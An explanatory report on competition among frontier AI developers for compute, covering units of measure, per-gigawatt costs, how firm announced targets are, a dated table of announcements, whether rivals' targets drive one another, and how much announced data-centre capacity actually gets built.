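# The compute race between frontier AI developers: how rivals' targets influence one another, and what follows

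## What are AI developers competing for, and what does a compute target mean?

Compute is the AI industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, compete to secure it. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Several of them announce how much compute they intend to have by a later date, and the amounts have grown so large that people commonly speak of a race. One company's plans may be pushing the others to build more, or each company could be responding to rising demand and paying little attention to its rivals. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the companies use compute for, what their numbers measure and how firmly they have committed to their plans.

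### What the chips do

A developer uses its compute for three things, which Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes as competing for the same chips. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research tries to make those models less likely to cause harm. The remaining chips are used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or write code for paying customers.

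Chips can move between these jobs because training a model and running it both consist largely of the same arithmetic. Anthropic describes its compute to investors as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But it also warns them that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones. Gan's example of such a mismatch is compute that was built for training and remains after the training ends.

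Most compute spending currently goes to research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (an S-1 is the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States). Gan estimates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Today's customers therefore directly explain only the smaller part of what such a company buys. The larger part is a bet on future models, and rivalry can influence that part most.

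### Who owns, who rents and who supplies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2025, and an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Both figures appear in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic has begun to set up its own data centres, but partners will secure the land and power and lease the compute to Anthropic.

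Google, Meta and xAI mostly own the AI compute they use. Google holds about a quarter of the world's total, more than any other company. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the rest with other systems, such as those that recommend videos. Epoch AI therefore cannot say whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Meta similarly uses many of its chips to select the advertisements and posts that people see. xAI is smaller and runs mainly on two sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

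Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which build data centres on a vast scale and rent out capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital expenditure of those three plus Oracle and Meta at about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than the five companies' operating cash flow.

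Smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale specialise in renting out AI chips. Anthropic has signed with all three. A developer that needs capacity quickly can turn to these firms when the hyperscalers are short of it.

Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry uses, and AMD sells a competing line. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, and OpenAI has a design called Jalapeño. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, using software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip.

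These roles overlap a good deal, so a developer's rival may also supply its compute and have an interest in its growth. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and sell competing AI products (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic tells investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete. SpaceX rents compute to both Anthropic and Google while its xAI division trains competing models. Nvidia invests in customers who then buy its chips, an arrangement that critics call circular financing.

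### Four units that do not convert

Announcements come in gigawatts, H100 equivalents, dollars of capital expenditure or dollars of commitments.

A gigawatt (GW) of electrical power is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average American generating capacity and about 90 percent of Britain's.

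The amount of computing in a gigawatt has been rising each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 0.2 GW in 2023, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Its 0.6 GW in 2024 was equivalent to about 400,000, and its 1.9 GW in 2025 to about 1.7 million. Computing per gigawatt therefore rose from roughly 500,000 H100s in 2023 to 900,000 in 2025, and a gigawatt promised for 2028 should hold more still. Companies' figures may also differ by about 15 percent depending on whether they count only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling.

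H100 equivalents come closer to measuring what researchers care about, but they are usually outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100 equivalents using their rated peak speed, and actual performance varies.

Capital expenditure is what an owner spends on buildings and machines in a given period, so a company that rents them has very little of it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

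Commitment totals cover payments over many years and depend on which obligations are included. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases for Anthropic, and as much as $750 billion with leases on chips. Two weeks later, an amended filing put all purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. The payments run to 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $900.9 billion is therefore not comparable with the roughly $800 billion that five of the world's largest technology companies will invest in 2026 alone. Adding the two figures would also count some computing twice, because Amazon's spending on servers for Anthropic and Anthropic's payments to Amazon cover the same machines.

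### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates for building a one-gigawatt site run from about $22 billion to $50 billion, and some go higher. The broker Bernstein published one of the more detailed calculations in October 2026, and 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps. Suppose the site uses Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest system, which comes in racks of 72 processors.

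- Cooling, power losses and other equipment use about 22 percent of the electricity, which leaves about 783 megawatts for the racks.
- Each rack draws about 220 kilowatts, so the site has room for about 3,557 of them.
- At $7.52 million each, the racks cost about $26.8 billion.
- Land and buildings add $4.5 billion, power equipment $3.2 billion, cooling $1.8 billion and other mechanical and electrical plant $3.2 billion, or $12.7 billion together.

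The total is $39.5 billion. The same method gives $34.6 billion with OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference system. Such estimates change quickly. 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that Bernstein had put a Rubin gigawatt at about $47 billion in June. Much of the fall since then comes from lower assumptions about memory prices and storage.

Van Nieuwerburgh gets $41 billion by scaling up a 200-megawatt training campus that costs $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of the campus's cost is computing equipment, and the rest is property and power infrastructure. *OpenAI On the Road to Trillion-Dollar Spending*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a round figure of $50 billion for construction, with no breakdown.

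The $22 billion figure is Meta's spending per gigawatt in one year, which could be well below the cost of a gigawatt. Bank of America's analysts divided Meta's projected capital spending for 2026, about $145 billion, by the 6.5 GW that Meta planned to switch on that year, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Stock Surges on Hidden AI Cost Breakthrough*. They had previously assumed $45 billion per gigawatt. But some of the 2026 money pays for sites that open later, earlier budgets paid for part of what opens in 2026, and Meta rents some capacity that other companies built. By October Bank of America was using $49 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, as reported in ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). For rough conversions, about $40 billion per gigawatt seems a fair middle value.

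Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. If the computing equipment lasts only three years, the figure is about $13 billion. Electricity is a small part of the cost, about $1.3 billion a year even at a high price according to Bernstein, so an owner saves little by leaving the machines idle.

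### How firm a target is

A target of 10 GW may be anything from a remark in an interview to a set of operating data centers. We can sort targets from weakest to strongest by how much would have to go wrong for the capacity not to appear.

1. Aspiration. An OpenAI executive has spoken of demand as high as 100 GW, which would cost about $5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Nobody has to pay anything if the figure never comes true.
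2. Letter of intent. In September 2025 Nvidia pledged to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. The two companies announced the plan as a letter of intent, meaning that they still had to negotiate the binding terms.
3. Cancellable contract. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the Colossus 1 data centre, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which relies on CNBC's reading of SpaceX's own prospectus. Over three years the rent comes to about $45 billion. The notice period secures less than $4 billion of it.
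4. Binding commitment. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, as reported by Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The money moves only as the suppliers deliver.
5. Site under construction. Meta began building its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana in 2024 with a budget of $10 billion, and in July 2026 it raised the plan to 5 GW and more than $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That is only about $10 billion per gigawatt, close to Bernstein's figure for everything except the racks, so the headline price probably leaves out most of the chips.
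6. Running capacity. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 belongs here.

The order is not perfect, because a project can have a binding commitment, which settles who will pay, without a building site, which is evidence that something will exist, or the reverse. Still, a well-informed rival should respond much more to the last three kinds than to the first, unless it takes the aspiration as a sign of what will follow.

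### When growth becomes an arms race

In an arms-race dynamic, each developer builds more because another has built more, or because it expects the other to. More precisely, two developers are in an arms race if each one's best response, the choice that serves it best, is to build more when the capacity it expects its rival to have rises and nothing else that affects its decision changes. Those other factors include customer demand, chip prices and the cost of borrowing.

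A simple pair of equations captures the difference. Let two similar developers choose capacities x₁ and x₂:

x₁ = a + b·x₂ and x₂ = a + b·x₁

Here a is the capacity each company would build with no rival, and b is how much it adds for every gigawatt its rival has. In an ordinary boom, b is zero and a grows. In an arms race, b is above zero, and as long as it stays below one, each company ends up with a/(1 − b). If a is 5 GW and b is one half, each builds 10 GW. If demand then raises a by 1 GW for both, each builds another 2 GW. If b is negative, each company builds less when its rival has more.

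A boom and a race can look identical from outside, because rival companies' computing capacities rise together in both. Growth faster than the industry's is also weak evidence of a race. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's grew about fourfold, which would fit a race. But Anthropic was probably growing even faster, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company with demand growing that quickly would want more chips even if it had no rivals.

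Better evidence would come from an event that changes one developer's plans for reasons specific to that developer. Suppose a local authority refuses OpenAI a large site. In an arms race the other developers would trim their plans, whereas in a boom they would carry on, or even build more to take the customers OpenAI could not serve. Similarly, if one developer suddenly raises its target without fresh news about demand, the others should raise theirs if they are racing. Timing alone is poor evidence, because large deals take months to negotiate and two companies may be reacting to the same news. Board papers or sworn testimony in which a company gave a rival's capacity as its reason for a purchase would be much stronger evidence.

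For a high enough price, at least one developer has chosen to rent spare capacity to a rival rather than protect its lead. xAI has rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A company that cared only about staying ahead would not do this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, calculates that the deal brings in about three times as much revenue per megawatt as other providers charge.

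## How have the announced targets grown, and in what order?

The largest targets have doubled or tripled since the start of 2025. OpenAI first planned 10 GW over four years, then raised its target to 30 GW by 2030. *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected about $364 billion of AI-related capital expenditure in their 2025 fiscal years. By October 2026, their combined budget for the year was $720 billion to $740 billion. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 GW in eleven months.

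The table lists the main announcements and leaks in order. The firmness column uses the grades from the previous section and two other labels. A budget is what a company tells shareholders it will spend in the current year, and a forecast is what it expects to spend or have later. A dash in the last column means the published or reported wording mentions no competitor.

| Date | Developer | Figure | Deadline | Firmness | Rivals mentioned |
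|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Jan 2025 | Microsoft | About $80bn | June 2025 | Budget | Google and Amazon, in passing |
| 21 Jan 2025 | OpenAI (Stargate) | $500bn, with $100bn to start immediately | Four years | Aspiration | – |
| 24 Jan 2025 | Meta | $60–65bn; about 1 GW | End of 2025 | Budget | – |
| 20 July 2025 | OpenAI | Over 1 million chips, then 100 times as many | End of 2025; none for the second figure | Forecast, then aspiration | – |
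| 22 July 2025 | OpenAI | 4.5 GW with Oracle | None given | Agreement to develop | – |
| 22–23 July 2025 | xAI | 50 million H100 equivalents | Five years | Aspiration | – |
| 22 Sept 2025 | OpenAI | At least 10 GW of Nvidia systems | First GW in late 2026 | Letter of intent | – |
| 23 Sept 2025 | OpenAI | 250 GW | 2033 | Aspiration (internal note) | – |
| Oct–Nov 2025 | OpenAI | About 30 GW and $1.4tn | Eight years | Mixed | – |
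| Nov 2025 | Google | Double AI capacity every six months | Open-ended | Aspiration (staff meeting) | Competition in general |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | At least $30bn; about 1 GW from Microsoft | None given | Binding commitment | – |
| Dec 2025 | Anthropic | $180bn on rented servers | 2029 | Forecast | – |
| Dec 2025 | xAI | More compute than all others combined | Five years | Aspiration | All of them |
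| Jan 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Over $640bn | End of 2026 | Budget, partly estimated | – |
| Early Apr 2026 | Anthropic | About 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom | From 2027 | Contract | – |
| 8 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | 30 GW | 2030 | Forecast | Anthropic |
| By Apr 2026 | OpenAI | About $600bn | End of the decade | Forecast | – |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $1.25bn a month to SpaceX | May 2029 | Cancellable contract | – |
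| June 2026 | Anthropic | At least 10 GW of its own leases | Next several years | Aspiration; letters for just over 1 GW | – |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 2 GW of AMD chips | From 2027 | Contract | – |
| July 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–745bn | End of 2026 | Budget | – |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | 3.2 GW in Georgia | 2028–2032 | Contracted power | – |
| 17 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | About 8 GW in Ohio | 2028–2032 | 20-year lease | – |
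| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | About $750bn, up from $665bn | 2030 | Forecast | – |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | $80bn; at least 460 MW from Lambda and Nscale | Six years | Contract | – |
| Oct 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740bn | End of 2026 | Budget | – |
| 16 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | 457 MW from TensorWave | Six years | Contract | – |

### 2025: from dollars to gigawatts

Microsoft's figure covered a fiscal year that was already half over. The company published it in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), a post urging the incoming Trump administration to fund research, support training in AI skills and help American companies compete with Chinese ones abroad. Microsoft mentioned Google's and Amazon's heavy investment as a sign of American strength, not as a reason for its own spending.

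OpenAI announced Stargate eighteen days later. Its *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company, led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years. It gave no figure in gigawatts. In July, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) called the plan a "commitment" to build 10 GW, which OpenAI now expected to exceed. The Oracle agreement brought the capacity under development to just over 5 GW, about half of that commitment.

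Three days after the Stargate announcement, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on Facebook that the company would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* (2025) reported that analysts had expected $51.3 billion. Meta had spent $38 billion to $40 billion in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

In July the companies stated their targets in chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would pass one million by the end of the year and that his team should now work out "how to 100x that lol", the technology site Tom's Hardware reported. Two days later, the Oracle agreement took OpenAI's planned total above two million. Within about a day of that, Elon Musk gave xAI's goal as 50 million H100 equivalents in five years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI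 GPUs* estimated that 50 million actual H100s would draw 35 GW, but that a later generation of Nvidia chips might do the same work with less than 5 GW. Rivals can therefore infer little from xAI's goal about how many data centres it will build.

OpenAI made three much larger announcements over two days in September. On the 22nd it published the letter of intent with Nvidia, for at least 10 GW (OpenAI, 2025). On the 23rd it announced five more Stargate sites with Oracle and SoftBank, and Altman told employees in a note that the long-term goal was 250 GW by 2033. Goldman reports that Altman put OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2025 at about 230 MW in the note, so the goal meant growing roughly a thousandfold in nine years. At $40 billion per gigawatt, 250 GW would cost about $10 trillion.

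Most of the escalation in autumn 2025 was in OpenAI's own targets, although the headline of *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) called the new sites a challenge to Meta and Microsoft. The computer scientist Andrew Chien told Fortune (2025) that a year and a half earlier the talk had been of 5 GW, and that "they've upped the ante to 10, 15, even 17." For comparison, JPMorgan estimated that American companies struck deals for 9 GW of AI data centres in all of 2025, up from 4 GW in 2024. Ann Davis Vaughan, who cited that estimate in The Information late in the year, thought 250 GW by 2033 unlikely and noted that people in the industry had begun to joke about "bragawatts".

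Altman then put the total for the deals OpenAI had already announced at about 30 GW and $1.4 trillion over eight years. He described the deals as commitments, though they included the Nvidia letter of intent. In November Google told its employees that it had to double its capacity for serving AI every six months, a roughly thousandfold increase in five years.

Musk's December goal stands out because he defined it relative to rivals' compute. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that xAI would have more compute than everyone else combined within five years. Taken literally, that goal would rise by a gigawatt for every gigawatt a competitor adds, and two companies could not both reach such a goal. Five months later, however, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, one of those rivals.

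### 2026: contracts and leases

Anthropic's total grew mainly through signed deals. On 6 September 2026, The Information counted at least 14.8 GW in deals since October 2025, at a cost of up to $517 billion over roughly ten years, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Amazon and Google supply 11 GW of this for more than $300 billion. The rest includes deals with Microsoft, AMD and smaller cloud firms, and a 401-megawatt lease in Kentucky. In November 2025, Anthropic also announced a $50 billion plan to develop sites in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack.

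The 14.8 GW total is approximate. It adds chip purchases to leased sites, and may count some capacity twice because AMD's chips will go into data centres that the two companies had not yet chosen, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* (2026). The 460 MW figure for Lambda and Nscale may be too low. At $80 billion over six years, it works out to about $29 billion per gigawatt a year, more than three times what Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt costs to own and run. Either the contracts cover more capacity, or Anthropic is paying a very high price.

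Much of the growth in Anthropic's dollar total comes from longer contracts and a broader count. In December 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. Nine months later the total was nearly three times as large, at $517 billion over ten years, but it also included chips and data-centre leases. Spread evenly, the first total is $45 billion a year over four years and the second is $52 billion a year, although the actual payments may be far from even.

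Anthropic also began to look for sites to lease directly from data-centre developers. By June it had signed more than ten non-binding letters for just over 1 GW in total and was aiming for at least 10 GW in the following years, according to 董's *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, which again relayed The Information. Anthropic can inspect the sites under these letters and drop any of them.

OpenAI gave investors its 30 GW target in an April memo that compared its plans with Anthropic's. It had identified more than 8 GW, and someone familiar with the plans told taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, that it had prospects for another 14 GW, which left about 8 GW with no known source. The largest addition since then is a campus in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that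 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, and that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. The campus's 10 GW power supply should support about 8 GW of computing equipment. The first 800 MW should open in 2028 and the last in 2032, so some of the campus will come too late for the 2030 target.

OpenAI's spending forecast rose more slowly than its deals might suggest. Quartz (2026) put it at about $600 billion through the end of the decade, and OpenAI later raised it to $665 billion and then, in August, to about $750 billion. These sums leave out most of the cost of capacity that opens near the end of that period. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, 30 GW would cost about $255 billion a year, most of which OpenAI would pay after 2030.

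### The hyperscalers' budgets

The large cloud and advertising companies usually publish their spending plans with their quarterly results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the plans for calendar 2026 as they stood at three points in the year.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
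| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |

Because the January figure for Microsoft is an estimate, the other three companies' plans are a better measure of the change. Their combined total rose about 11 percent, from $490–520 billion to $550–570 billion, and nearly all of the increase came by July. In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

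Executives mostly explain these budgets by pointing to demand. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reviewed the early-2026 earnings calls of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and found that demand from customers and from the companies' own products still exceeded available capacity. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion together.

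In capacity, Meta's plan to switch on 6.5 GW in 2026 compares with about 1 GW in its plan for 2025.

Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. In February 2025 Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. That is roughly $18 billion a year, less than a third of what Meta planned to spend in 2025. Alibaba later said it would spend more.

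### Targets that came down

OpenAI made the largest downward revision, from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. The first total covers eight years and the second five, so the annual average fell by roughly a third, from $175 billion to about $120 billion. The August forecast of $750 billion raises that average to $150 billion. OpenAI may not have cancelled much, because the earlier total included later years, and payments on long contracts tend to rise as new sites open.

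OpenAI also changed who would own its data centres. 董 reports that the joint venture announced as Stargate did not go ahead and that OpenAI shelved plans to build its own sites in the near term, preferring to lease. Oracle and SoftBank remained its partners, and OpenAI kept the name Stargate for its projects in general. It has since decided to lead the design and financing of a site in Georgia.

In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The change delayed about 3 percent of the planned spending and is weak evidence of how much compute Microsoft wants.

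The latest possible reduction followed the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which candidates who favour limits on new data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The next day OpenAI's executives discussed whether to revise their capacity expectations for 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). They announced no cuts. Two days later the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the expansion would go ahead to meet customer demand (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). Another deal followed on 16 November, for 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from the cloud firm TensorWave (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

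In none of these cases is there a sign that a company cut its plans because a rival had cut first.

### Which announcements followed a rival's

Four announcements came within about three days of a competitor's. Meta announced its budget after the Stargate announcement, and Musk announced his target of 50 million chips after OpenAI's agreement with Oracle. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its memo in the same week that Anthropic announced its deal with Google and Broadcom. Mujtaba reports in *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030* that OpenAI also publicised the 30 GW goal one day after Amazon and Anthropic announced an expansion of their own. OpenAI went first in two of these pairs and Anthropic in the other two, so no single company led each time.

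Some announcements will fall close together by chance, so timing alone does not show that one caused another. If a company's rivals make 20 major announcements at random times over the roughly 700 days the table covers, the chance that at least one falls in the three days before any given announcement by that company is about 8 percent. Among 25 announcements, we would then expect about two close pairs even if the companies ignored one another. The table has four, but it leaves out many smaller deals, and including them would raise the number expected by chance. Earnings seasons raise it further, because several companies publish budgets within days of one another whatever their rivals do.

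The details of the four pairs also count against the idea that companies changed their building plans in reply to rivals. Meta could hardly have drawn up a $65 billion budget in three days, and it would normally have published the figure with its results on 29 January anyway. OpenAI's 30 GW target wasn't new in April 2026 either, since Altman had used about the same number the previous autumn. Rivals could have influenced the timing and presentation of the announcements. Zuckerberg released Meta's budget five days early on Facebook, which Bloomberg called unconventional, and OpenAI presented its target alongside estimates of Anthropic's capacity. Musk's July post is the easiest of the four to read as a reply, because he could write it in minutes and it didn't commit xAI to anything.

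Few of the announcements mention a competitor. Microsoft mentioned Google and Amazon in passing, Musk compared xAI with everyone else, and OpenAI compared itself with Anthropic in a memo. Google spoke to its staff about competition only in general terms. Otherwise the companies spoke mainly of customers, better models or American leadership. When Anthropic signed with Google and Broadcom, for example, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was trying "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth". Public wording is weak evidence of motive, however, because companies have good reason to talk about demand when they want money from investors and about China when they want help from Washington. Two of the clearest comparisons, Musk's and OpenAI's, came from a chief executive known for provocation and from a memo meant only for investors.

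## How much of the announced capacity gets built?

Frontier developers' own large sites are mostly getting built, though often months late. Most of the announced capacity that never gets built belongs to lesser-known companies whose projects had no power supply, permits or customers. A rival's target is therefore worth taking seriously if it is tied to identifiable sites, many of which outsiders can check using satellite images.

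### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI publishes detailed open estimates of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then search local permit records. An application for an air-quality permit, for example, usually lists the site's backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand.

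Cooling equipment provides another estimate. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the fans and chillers outside a building indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from the specifications of similar products, and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

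Whole-site power = IT power × 1.2 for hyperscalers, or 1.4 for most other owners

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment alone can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Opening dates are also approximate, because Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

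In November 2026, Epoch AI's database had 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that the database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. If the missing sites use similar chips, the world has about 33 GW of AI capacity, though the figure could be anywhere from 19 to 50 GW. OpenAI's 30 GW target for 2030 is roughly as large as all the AI capacity running today.

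The table shows six of the largest sites, using Epoch AI data that AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* republished in November.

| Site | Users | Running now | Planned | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 2,310 MW | March 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 2,065 MW | February 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | November 2026 |
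| Fairwater Atlanta | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 859 MW | June 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 471 MW | 1,328 MW | July 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | 2,715 MW | May 2028 |

Abilene has probably reached its planned size, although it appears to be 330 MW short of its November target. The "running now" figures match Epoch AI's figures for IT power, whereas the planned figures appear to cover the whole site. Multiplying Abilene's 824 MW of IT power by 1.4 gives the planned 1,154 MW. The same mismatch explains the apparent shortfall at Fairwater Atlanta. The other four sites have a lot left to build, but their planned dates are in 2027 and 2028.

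According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to first operation in under two years. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### What the developers use and spend

Satellite images rarely show who is using the chips inside a building, so Epoch AI estimates each developer's share from disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, press reports and outside analysts' estimates. OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its capacity, which implies 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports a similar figure, 1.64 million, calculated from OpenAI's cloud bill and the going hourly price of a chip.

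Anthropic's 1.4 GW is much less certain because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI gives it a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025 ($6.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion). Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. OpenAI seems unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated the figure, because it wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was ahead.

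Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Owning and running a gigawatt of capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, so $40 billion would pay for about 4.7 GW, or less after suppliers' profits. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

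Even so, five frontier developers together used about half of the world's AI compute or less at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.58 million H100 equivalents for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. With OpenAI's, they add up to about 6.1 million. If chips take three months to go from sale to use, the world had roughly 16 million in operation, and the five developers' share was about 38 percent. If chips take six months, the world total falls to about 12 million and the share rises to about half. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent.

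### The growth that the targets require

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.9 GW. To reach 30 GW by the end of 2030, it has to grow by a factor of 15.8 in five years:

(30 ÷ 1.9)^(1/5) ≈ 1.74, or about 74 percent a year

If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity each year, it would pass 30 GW around the middle of 2028. Reaching Altman's target of 250 GW by 2033 would take slower growth, about 84 percent a year. The table compares these rates with Anthropic's.

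| Path | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, actual | 0.2 GW (2023) | 1.9 GW (2025) | 3.1 times |
| OpenAI, internal forecast | 1.9 GW (2025) | About 12 GW (2027) | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, target | 1.9 GW (2025) | 30 GW (2030) | 1.74 times |
| Anthropic, OpenAI's estimate | 1.4 GW (2025) | 7–8 GW (2027) | 2.2–2.4 times |
| Anthropic, if all its recent deals are running by 2030 | 1.4 GW (2025) | 16.2 GW (2030) | 1.63 times |

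Epoch AI interprets an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 as 12 GW. If OpenAI gets there, its capacity will need to grow only 36 percent a year afterwards to reach the target of 30 GW in 2030. Most of the difficulty in meeting that target therefore comes in the next year or so.

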